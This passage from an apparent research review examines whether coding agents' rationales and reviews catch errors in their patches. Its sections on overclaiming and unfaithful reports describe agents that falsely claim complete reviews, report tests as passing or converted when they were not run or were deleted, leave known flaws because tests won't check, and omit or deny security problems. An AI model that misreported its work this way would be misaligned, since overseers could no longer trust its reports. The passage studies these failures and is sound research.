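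Asking for too many objections can have the reverse effect. *When debiasing backfires* describes two experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was predictable all along. Participants listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult and showed more hindsight bias, presumably because the difficulty suggested that there weren't many alternatives. A language model may not respond to difficulty this way, but a person who struggles to list ten faults in a patch could easily decide that the patch is fine.

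### Reviewers told to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried both kinds of question on coding agents. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Agents running on three models attempted the tasks, and other agents on the same models estimated the chance of success. Some estimated it before the work began, some at three points during it, and some after seeing the finished patch. The estimating agents could read the code but not run it.

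| Model | Patches that succeeded | Estimate before the work | Ordinary review of the patch | Fault-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The ordinary reviewers overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Seeing the patch also didn't clearly help them tell good work from bad. Their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. For all three models, agents that had seen only the task did slightly better, though the differences could be due to chance. For a task in the web browser qutebrowser, an agent that hadn't seen a patch gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software that qutebrowser runs on. The reviewer of the finished patch found its logic sound and gave it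 an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

Doubts during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to solve.

The fault-finding prompt told reviewers that their job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to report them before estimating a patch's chance of success. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of success. With the fault-finding prompt, that share fell to 45%.

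One of these patches was for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The task was to make its search results include a book's identifier in Project Runeberg, a digital archive of Nordic literature. The patch added one line, which put `id_project_runeberg` on the list of fields the catalogue requests from its search engine by default. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched the treatment of other providers' identifiers and gave the patch 85%. The fault-finding reviewer also checked `get_doc`, the function that builds each search result, and found that it doesn't include the new field. Even if the search engine returned the identifier, it would never appear in the results. This reviewer gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed.

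As in the Redis case, the edited code looks fine, and the problem is in code the patch doesn't touch. The ordinary reviewer was satisfied that the change followed a convention, while the fault-finding reviewer asked where the data went next. But Kaddour and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the benefit, and the fault-finding prompt doesn't always work so well. When a fault-finding reviewer examined the failed patch that an ordinary reviewer had rated at 92%, it mentioned minor concerns, dismissed them, and gave the patch 85%.

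The fault-finding reviewers also averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary reviewers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reading more code, as with Ugare and Chandra's certificates. The ordinary reviewers only had to estimate whether the patch was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would do if it had to defend the patch.

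### A general drop in confidence

A fall from 72% to 45% sounds like better judgment, but reviewers who marked every patch down by the same amount could produce it too. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two explanations by measuring how far the fault-finding prompt lowered estimates for patches that worked and for patches that failed:

| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on failing patches | AUROC, ordinary → fault-finding |
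|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

With GPT, the fault-finding prompt lowered estimates almost equally for good and bad patches. Simple recalibration, which uses known outcomes to convert each stated probability into a more realistic one, brought the estimates closer to GPT's actual success rate. The average gap was 0.01 after recalibration, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding prompt and 0.42 for ordinary review. But recalibration keeps the patches in the same order, so it doesn't help rank good patches above bad ones.

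Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failing patches than for working ones, as they should if looking for faults helps. But neither difference was significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked. Even if Claude's improvement is real, an AUROC of 0.64 means that a failing patch would still get a higher estimate than a working one more than a third of the time. So there is good evidence that asking for faults makes reviewers less confident, but only weak evidence that it helps them tell failing patches from working ones.

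### When models reject correct code

Extra suspicion does more damage when more of the work is correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs from three benchmarks, with a correct and a faulty version of each. The models had to decide whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another asked for a yes or no followed by a short explanation. The longest asked for the verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation of the fault and a corrected program.

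The table below covers the two larger benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs the model rejected, then the percentage of faulty programs it accepted.

| Benchmark and model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, then explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 26 / 2 | 59 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 / 2 | 34 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
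| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 / 9 | 23 / 7 | 34 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 / 17 | 87 / 7 | 84 / 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 / 7 | 31 / 15 | 49 / 5 |
| **MBPP** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 36 / 4 | 74 / 0 | 88 / about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 / 7 | 56 / 7 | 62 / 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35 / 10 | 35 / 11 | 40 / 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 / 4 | 92 / 0 | 88 / 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 61 / 5 | 48 / 7 | 74 / 4 |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than when asked only for a verdict, including on the third benchmark, QuixBugs. Asking for an explanation alone had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o and Llama rejected far more correct programs, Gemini's results barely changed, and Mistral rejected fewer.

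The extra caution can lead to many more wrong rejections. GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict and 120 with the longest prompt, while accepting four fewer faulty programs. The share of its rejected programs that were faulty fell from 79% to 58%. If wrongly rejecting a program is as bad as wrongly accepting one, the longest prompt would be the better choice only if more than about 95% of the programs were faulty.

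Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Jin and Chen give two sets of results for the longest prompt, apparently from separate runs. On HumanEval, Claude rejected 36% of the correct programs in one set and 46% in the other, and Gemini rejected 34% and 25%. The large increases for GPT-4o are less likely to be noise, since they appear in both sets. The models are also old, and the programs are much shorter than the changes an agent typically makes.

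In both longer prompts, the verdict came before the explanation. A model writes its text in order, so the explanation couldn't have changed the verdict. The instruction must have changed it, perhaps because asking the model to explain and fix faults suggested that there were some. The longest prompt asked for an explanation only if the model had found the code wrong, so it was closer to asking for faults than for a defence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning about code makes judgments worse. In earlier work cited by Jin and Chen, models did better when they analysed the code before giving a verdict.

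The explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts. Using GPT-4o to compare the two, Jin and Chen found 147 contradictions in Gemini's answers, and in 88% of these Gemini had approved the program and then described a defect in it. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, almost always by rejecting a program and then explaining why it was fine. This somewhat supports the view that explaining exposes mistakes, since a model can apparently describe a problem it missed in its verdict. But Jin and Chen don't say how many of the defects Gemini described were real, and Gemini described them only after it had given its verdict.

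When models rejected correct code, 48% of their complaints were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on requirements that nobody had stated. Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, it identified the right type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so a developer who acted on its diagnosis could easily fix the wrong thing.

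Jin and Chen's results are compatible with those of Kaddour and colleagues. Kaddour's reviewers began far too optimistic about a set of patches that mostly failed, so almost anything that lowered their estimates made them more realistic. In Jin and Chen's study, half of the programs were correct, and the models already rejected at least a quarter of those when asked only for a verdict. Before adding a fault-finding prompt, a developer would need to find out which situation is closer to their own by counting both the good changes a reviewer rejects and the bad ones it approves.

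### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's remedy is to stop taking the model's complaint on trust. If a model rejects a program, it also has to supply a corrected version, and a computer can run the two side by side. Their filter uses the benchmark's own tests and extra ones that GPT-4o writes from the requirement:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the original.
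- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken working code, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone, and the model can judge again with the failed tests in view, up to twice. If that settles nothing, its verdict stands.

On average across the five models, the filter cut the share of correct programs that were rejected from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP, and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. The share of faulty programs that were accepted usually rose by less than three percentage points.

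These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because it had access to the benchmark's tests. A developer with tests that good could run them on the original program and wouldn't need the model's assessment. With only the agent's own tests, the filter would probably miss many hidden errors.

A proposed fix is still useful when the tests are weaker, because it makes a vague complaint specific. If the original and the fix behave differently on some input, someone can check which behaviour the task requires. If nobody can find such an input, there is less reason to believe the complaint. For the OpenLibrary patch, a fix to `get_doc` would make the identifier appear in a search result where the original patch leaves it out, and anyone could see which result the task called for.

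*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) builds a similar check into the fault-finding prompt. After an agent submits a patch, the prompt tells it to "Assume it is wrong until you prove otherwise". The agent must work out the correct result from the issue before looking again at what its patch produces, then write a throwaway script that compares the two. The prompt's stated reason for this order is that wrong patches most often pass review when the reviewer takes the expected result from the current code. The agent goes through the procedure up to three times.

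### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of a required rationale. Researchers would give one agent a set of finished patches, require a rationale for some and an equal amount of other checking for the rest, and count the hidden errors found and the false alarms in each group. Adding a group with a fault-finding prompt would also show whether it matters if the prompt asks for a defence or for faults.

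*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) has nearly the right design but tests reviews instead of rationales. An ordinary review and a review with a kit of reusable guidance both started from the same conversation and patch by a Claude agent. The original patches solved 33 of 44 tasks. They solved 32 after the ordinary review and 33 after the guided one, even though the guided review took an average of 26 turns. An unchanged total could include some repairs and an equal number of new faults, and 44 tasks are too few to detect a small benefit. But in a larger study of 500 tasks, the guided review left the outcome unchanged in 490, while editing 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after the review.

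Agents also miss much of what they look for when asked to find a specific kind of fault. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), agents audited their own diffs for code that the task didn't need. They found 36% of it, and 66% of what they flagged was unneeded. An automatic method, which removed pieces of the patch and reran the tests visible to the agent, found 67% of the unneeded code but raised more false alarms, as only 46% of what it removed was unneeded.

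*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a rationale. Its system, RETRACE, reconstructs a rationale from the bug report and the record of the agent's work without looking at the finished patch, so the rationale can't be fitted to the patch after the fact. Separately, it reads the patch without the bug report and infers what problem the patch appears to solve. It then compares this inferred problem with the real report, checks the patch against the rationale, and has the agent revise its work if something doesn't match.

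RETRACE raised the share of tasks solved by 7 percentage points with GPT-5-mini, to 63.2%, and by 3.6 points with MiniMax-2.5, to 79.4%, on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. It also outperformed Self-Refine, which uses a similar amount of computation to have a model criticise and revise its own work. This suggests that a rationale can help when something compares it with the patch and the agent can still make changes. It doesn't show that writing the rationale would help by itself, because Li and colleagues changed several things at once.

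RETRACE might still miss the Redis error. Someone reading that patch without the task description would probably infer that Flipt had been accepting invalid Redis settings, which is the problem the agent had to solve. The patch also does what the agent intended. The error would most likely be caught by the rule that every step in the reconstructed rationale needs support from the bug report, the code the agent read, or an earlier step. If the agent had never opened the loader, "The loader calls validate" would fail that test, unless the model reconstructing the rationale made the same assumption.

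## Which errors show up in what the agent says

A sceptical reader, or a program that tests a rationale's claims, can catch a mistaken assumption only if it appears in the rationale. How much a rationale can reveal therefore depends on how often faulty changes come with false statements, and on whether those statements appear in the short text that a reviewer reads.

### False claims behind failing patches

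Wang and colleagues, whose study supplied the Redis case, looked for such statements in the reasoning traces of 400 runs. Four open-weight models each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A language model split the task-related parts of each trace into single claims, such as what an existing function returns or what the task requires. A checking agent then compared every claim with the task description, the original code and the relevant library documentation.

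A run contained 191 checkable claims on average, and the checking agent rejected 11.2% of them. The researchers reviewed 896 of these rejections by hand and agreed with 86.3%, which lowers the estimated share of false claims to about 9.6%. The true share could be higher, because they didn't search for false claims that the checker had let through.

The checker rejected 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaves and 14.7% of claims that a particular fix would work, but only 5.5% of claims about what the task requires. An agent can usually read the requirements in the task description, but it has to infer how the code behaves after reading only part of it.

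False claims are so common that finding one barely helps predict whether the patch failed. At least one appeared in 186 of the 188 failed runs and in 205 of the 212 successful ones, so learning that a run contains a false claim raises the chance that its patch failed from 47.0% to 47.6%. Many false claims do no harm because the patch doesn't rely on them or because the agent discovers the error in time. In one run, an agent assumed that Qt, a toolkit for building applications, treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected the assumption when one of its own checks failed.

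For each of the 188 failing patches, the researchers wrote an edit that made it pass the tests and meet the task's requirements, then read the whole trace for false claims that could explain the defects. They found 182 such claims, with at least one in 127 of the cases (68%). The checker had found 4,741 false claims in the same runs, so only about one in 26 led directly to a defect.

One of the 182 concerned NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It considered whether the comparison should be case-sensitive and decided, "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

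The automatic checker had rejected 150 of the 182 claims that caused defects (82%), but it didn't separate them from the other false claims it rejected. A reviewer who received its full list would have to work through about 25 other false claims for each one that had caused a defect.

### Correcting a claim before submission

Wang and colleagues then tested whether these claims had caused the defects. They reran each failed attempt up to the moment before submission, told the agent that one of its claims was wrong and why, and asked it to revise its patch. In 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), the new patch fixed the defect linked to that claim, but it completed the task in only 21 (11.5%).

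The first figure is high because the researchers already knew that the patch had failed, why it had failed, and which claim was responsible. The agent only had to act on the correction, typically by changing 13 lines in a patch of about 100. The two newer models fixed the defect every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed it in 77% of its replays, and in three of the remaining replays it submitted the same patch again.

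The second figure is low partly because most of the patches had other defects. In runs with at least one such claim, fixes for those claims made up an average of only 40% of the lines that needed changing. Even when the researchers corrected all of a run's important claims in one message, they rescued only 22 of the 188 failed attempts. The tests also missed many repairs. Although 162 replays fixed a defect, only 34 passed more tests than before, since the tests don't cover cases like a reserved tag typed in capitals. The 11.5% therefore understates how much the code improved.

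Neither figure estimates what a required rationale would achieve. The 89% covers only what happens once the agent has been told the truth. A rationale would have the same effect as the researchers' message only if the agent included the crucial claim and someone then picked it out, discovered that it was false and told the agent the truth.

The claims also came from reasoning traces, which averaged almost 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and included doubts and shortcuts as well as conclusions. In another run, an agent knowingly left a flaw in place because "tests won't check". An agent defending its change in a few sentences would probably leave out both that remark and "Probably exact", even though a reviewer would learn more from them than from most of the claims it kept.

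### Defects without a false claim

In the other 61 failing patches, about a third, the researchers found no false claim that led directly to a defect. Some of these defects arose during editing. One agent correctly decided to move several functions to a new file. It deleted one of them from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it to the new file. Another agent wrote part of its patch by hand and gave the wrong number of lines, which cut the submitted file short.

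A rationale might reveal errors like these more often than a trace does. Wang and colleagues excluded claims about the agent's own edits, but rationales contain many such claims. For example, "I moved all the functions to the new file" would be false, and anyone could refute it by opening the file. Their figure of one third is therefore not a firm estimate of how many errors a rationale would fail to mention. A requirement that the agent overlooked entirely is harder to catch, since the rationale may never mention it.

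Sometimes an agent's explanation is sound even though the work it describes contains an error. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asking it to sign the proof off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly, giving the condition the standard argument needs instead of the weaker one in the file. The restated proof is valid, so a reader could find the error only by comparing it with the original. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and didn't check what was on the page. A coding agent could similarly write that its condition accepts only true and false when the code also accepts the number 1.

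### Reviews that never happened

Claims about what the agent did are easier to check than claims about how the code behaves, because the agent's command log shows which files it opened and which tests it ran. Smyth and colleagues used such logs to build OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five reviewing jobs. In one, the agent audits the security of a 100-file billing service, and in another it vets 240 mathematical proofs. Each job contains one to four planted defects, and the agent is prompted to say how it scoped its review.

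The researchers tested twelve models in a total of 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The commercial models left files unread even though they had room for all of them at once.

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% came with a claim to have read everything, and another 27.5% did not mention that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4% (the two percentages are rounded). In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. A report can also be misleading when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

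An agent's claim to have done a complete review was therefore weak evidence that it had. At most 366 of the 775 such claims, fewer than half, could have been true, because only 366 agents had read something from every file.

| What the agent read and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
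| Left files unread and said so | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Admissions are still useful because readers can see that the work needs further review.

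In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents or forbade them to. Delegating agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9% for agents working alone. When their reviews were incomplete, delegating agents' reports were misleading more often (93.8% versus 80.7%). But far fewer of their reviews were incomplete, so about 30% of all their runs ended in a misleading report, compared with about 46% for agents working alone.

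These rates don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour, which seems to be rare on small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and coding tool on small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so twice.

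### How often real reports are wrong

The best evidence on everyday use comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They call such claims unfaithful, meaning only that the records don't support them, whatever the agent's reasons were. They present the figure, which includes small errors such as a wrong count, as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

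Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 false claims that agents admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often when it had also made real edits and tests had passed. Less often, the agent misdescribed a result, attributed evidence to the wrong thing, or presented a guess as an established cause. One agent reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered an older version. Users had noticed all 339 claims, so the mix may be different among those that nobody caught.

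In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the interface still requested 100 results every time, which overrode the new default. As in the Redis case, the error was in code that the agent hadn't changed, and the user could find it by testing the agent's false claim.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, reports a much lower rate for the same collection, with severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. The rate was 0.1% in 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. The gap between 37% and 1.8% is mostly due to the study's definition, which counted a case as severe only if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting an untested change into production. In one example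 of overselling, an agent couldn't convert a test to a new format, so it deleted the test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then reported the integration tests as converted.

Software can catch many false reports when it has the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with what the agent actually did. It found 87.0% of the false claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were right. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were right. The team also decided which claims were false, so the detector may miss some of the same errors they missed. It also catches only misreported work, so it would miss a wrong change that the agent reported accurately.

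Developers also cover misreported work in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour seen in coding. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the part of Anthropic's June 2026 card that draws on 886 real sessions inside the company. In some of them, Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

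The same card also reports progress. A consultancy's guide to the card (Digital Applied, 2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Claude Fable 5, which the card also covers, gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, so honesty on one test evidently doesn't guarantee honesty on another. Anthropic also found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed a deployer's instructions to lie. This is a reason to be careful with prompts that assume a change is right.

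### What a short account leaves out

Reports can also mislead by being short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and could compare the final report with the log in 5,115 of them. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

Readers don't need to hear about every file an agent opened, but a short claim can hide a missing step. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim. The model rejected 35.3% of the claims, but it agreed with a human reader only 56% of the time, so they draw no conclusion from the rejection rate.

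They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it actually did. This is suggestive at best, because the comparison uses only broad types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands. But a skipped step is a likely place for a hidden error, and a report that follows the plan would conceal it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much readers miss when they rely on an agent's reports. They wrote 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed, what the agent had decided and what risks remained. A model that could read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, while one that saw only the user's instructions and the agent's reports answered 52.0% correctly. In 30 tasks where the fix had passed hidden tests, the gap at the end of the task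 was still 35 percentage points.

When the researchers put the questions to the agents themselves, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. They had the information but hadn't reported it. In one Django task, an agent had worked out that users of certain customised sites might get a server error after changing their password and then visiting from another device, but its reports didn't mention this.

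A model wrote the questions, and some were about details that no reviewer would need. But the gap was only somewhat smaller for questions that two models both judged relevant to supervising the work, at 36 points compared with 41 overall. A bigger limit is that all the answers were already in the record, and an agent that can recall what it noticed may still be unaware of an error it missed.

Agents also leave security problems they have noticed out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where a planted file could run in place of the module a program was supposed to load. In 62 trials the agent ran the planted code. It showed awareness of a security risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the problem in its final report in only 13. Some of those reports falsely denied that the code had run.

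Reports can also be improved without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, readers answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, up from 67.2% with the originals. Xu and colleagues then looked at cases where a report had mentioned the right subject but said too little about it. Mentioning the subject again made no difference. Adding the relevant evidence raised accuracy by 19 points, but the researchers chose that evidence while able to see the answers.

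### Which claims to keep

A short rationale has to leave out most of what an agent believed while it worked. A rationale with four claims drawn at random from the 191 in an average trace would include any particular claim about 2% of the time. Agents don't choose at random, but one trying to win approval has little reason to include the claims it is least sure of.

The most useful claims to keep in a rationale are facts about existing code that the change depends on, and how the agent knows them. Agents often get such facts wrong, and the diff doesn't show them. The agent should also explain how it interpreted the task wherever the wording was ambiguous. Agents misread requirements less often, but misreadings made up a third of the claims that Wang and colleagues traced to defects. To make room, the agent can drop general remarks about following conventions and the list of edited files, which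 the diff already shows.

When an agent claims that something works, Yang and colleagues recommend that it name the version, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and whatever is still unverified. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it would run in, then assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. The agent could have said just as briefly, "It starts with a stand-in, but I haven't tried the real program," and the user would have known what to test. Under the rubric that Transluce used to judge overselling, a hedge counts only if it names the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" doesn't excuse tests that the agent never ran.

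For the NodeBB change, such a rationale could be as short as this constructed example:

> Reserved tags match exactly, including upper and lower case. I assumed this and did not check how NodeBB stores tags.

A reviewer who read it would know to open the code that stores tags, where the conversion to lower case is easy to see. Nobody seems to have tested whether rationales written this way expose more errors, and Yang and colleagues say the effect of their own proposals is also untested. The example depends on the agent knowing that it had guessed. The Redis agent expressed no doubt that the loader would call its method, so asking it to list its doubts might have produced nothing. Asking it for the file and line where the loader calls the method would have sent it, or its reviewer, to the loader's code.

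## What a written rationale does to the reviewer

Citing a file and line number helps only if the reviewer opens the file. If justifying finished work amounts to advocacy, a rationale should make the reviewer less likely to open it, because it suggests that somebody has already looked. A rationale with checkable claims should help reviewers catch more errors if such claims are what help people find them. Most studies of code review measure how quickly changes get accepted and how people feel about the process, and few count the errors that reviewers catch.

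### Why reviewers want reasons

In *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012) surveyed 180 developers, testers and program managers at Microsoft. Participants rated a change's rationale as the most important of 15 kinds of information they might need about it. The rationale was also the easiest to get, at least when the change's author had written a good description.

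Whether the change breaks code elsewhere was the only question that scored above 2, on a scale from 0 to 3, for both importance and difficulty. Participants also found it hard to tell whether a change had missed other code that needed editing. One engineer explained that other components often rely on unwritten assumptions about the changed one. The Redis and OpenLibrary errors both involved code that the agent hadn't edited. A rationale therefore gives reviewers the information they most want, but hidden errors often involve things that a statement of purpose doesn't cover.

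A rationale can cover more than a change's purpose. For *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant interviewed 20 developers and ran two surveys with 26 responses each. The developers split the rationale for a commit (a recorded change) into 15 parts, including its goal, the alternatives considered, its side effects and how the author had validated it. They struggled most to find side effects and alternatives, and alternatives were among the parts they recorded least often. So a description can clearly explain a change's purpose and still omit information a reviewer would need to find a fault.

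A missing rationale also confuses reviewers. In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues analysed 54 survey responses and 307 comments in which Android reviewers expressed confusion. They identified 30 causes, and a missing rationale was the most frequent, with 66 of 507 mentions. Confused reviewers usually asked for information or studied the existing code, but a few approved the change anyway. One described this as "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing", and called it clearly the worst option.

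A good rationale could prevent some of those blind approvals. But confusion also leads reviewers to ask questions, and a rationale that gives a wrong answer in advance, like the constructed Redis one, can stop them from asking.

### Annotated changes at Cisco

The best-known evidence comes from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006, in which Smart Bear, a seller of code-review software, examined how developers used its tool on a teleconferencing product. Its summary in CM Crossroads covers 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to the change beforehand to guide the reviewers. Those reviews had "barely any defects" compared with the others.

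In a book that Conley quotes in *Research Proposal #1*, Jason Cohen, the company's founder, reported that reviewers of annotated changes never found more than 30 defects per 1,000 lines and most often found none. By comparison, the summary suggests expecting at least 50 per 1,000 lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code.

These figures count the defects that reviewers found, so they don't show how many remained. The limit of 30 is a maximum, and 375 reviews are less likely to include an extreme value than 2,125. The size of the changes matters even more. One defect in a 20-line change is a density of 50 per 1,000 lines, so a maximum of 30 means that reviewers found nothing in any annotated change of 33 lines or fewer. In the same study, defect density fell sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines. If authors mostly annotated their larger changes, the densities would have been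 lower even if the notes had no effect.

Smart Bear considered two explanations for any effect the notes had. Authors may have noticed mistakes while retracing their steps and fixed them before the review. Or the notes may have made reviewers less critical. If an author writes "Here's where I call foo()", the reviewer may confirm that the code calls foo() and never ask whether it should.

To decide between these explanations, the team examined a random sample of 300 annotated reviews. It favoured the first because many reviewers argued with the notes or thought about effects elsewhere in the code. This shows that the notes didn't stop everyone from thinking, but not that reviewers were as critical as they would have been without notes, or that the code's authors had already fixed the missing defects.

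Conley, who was planning research on the question, suspected that the notes did harm. But Conley's own search through the review systems of several other software projects produced some of the best evidence for Smart Bear's explanation. In the few annotated changes Conley found, some authors had written that they had just noticed a mistake and would update the diff. Annotating a diff, or just rereading it to annotate it, does sometimes expose an error. Conley listed the kinds of notes without counting them, so it is unclear how often this happens.

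Conley proposed planting bugs in a change, writing notes for it, and showing the notes to only some of the reviewers. This would directly measure how the notes affect reviewers. Conley thought that finding no harm would confirm Smart Bear's explanation, but it could also be that careful programmers are both more likely to annotate their changes and less likely to make mistakes.

Separating all three explanations would take more data. Researchers could randomly choose which authors have to annotate, save the code before and after annotation, and count the faults the authors fix. They could also track bugs found after release. Few should turn up if the authors had already fixed the faults, whereas faults that reviewers overlooked would still be in the code.

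Even if Smart Bear is right, the Cisco developers could still edit their code when they wrote their notes. If an agent can't reopen its change, its rationale can affect only the reviewer.

### Where notes direct attention

Several experiments have tested how other kinds of text affect reviewers. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review one of two code changes. Half saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out a bug. Each change contained another bug of the same kind and one of a different kind.

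| Bug to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change, same kind (missing check for an empty value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same kind (special case in the logic) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment helped a great deal when it concerned a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally look for. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are useful reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because in both changes the reviewers who saw the comment found somewhat fewer bugs of the other kind (63% overall, compared with 71% for reviewers who saw no comment). That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment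 was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer effect on where people look. In the study, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They started some reviews without an existing review, some from a review written by GPT-4, and some from a review that correctly listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

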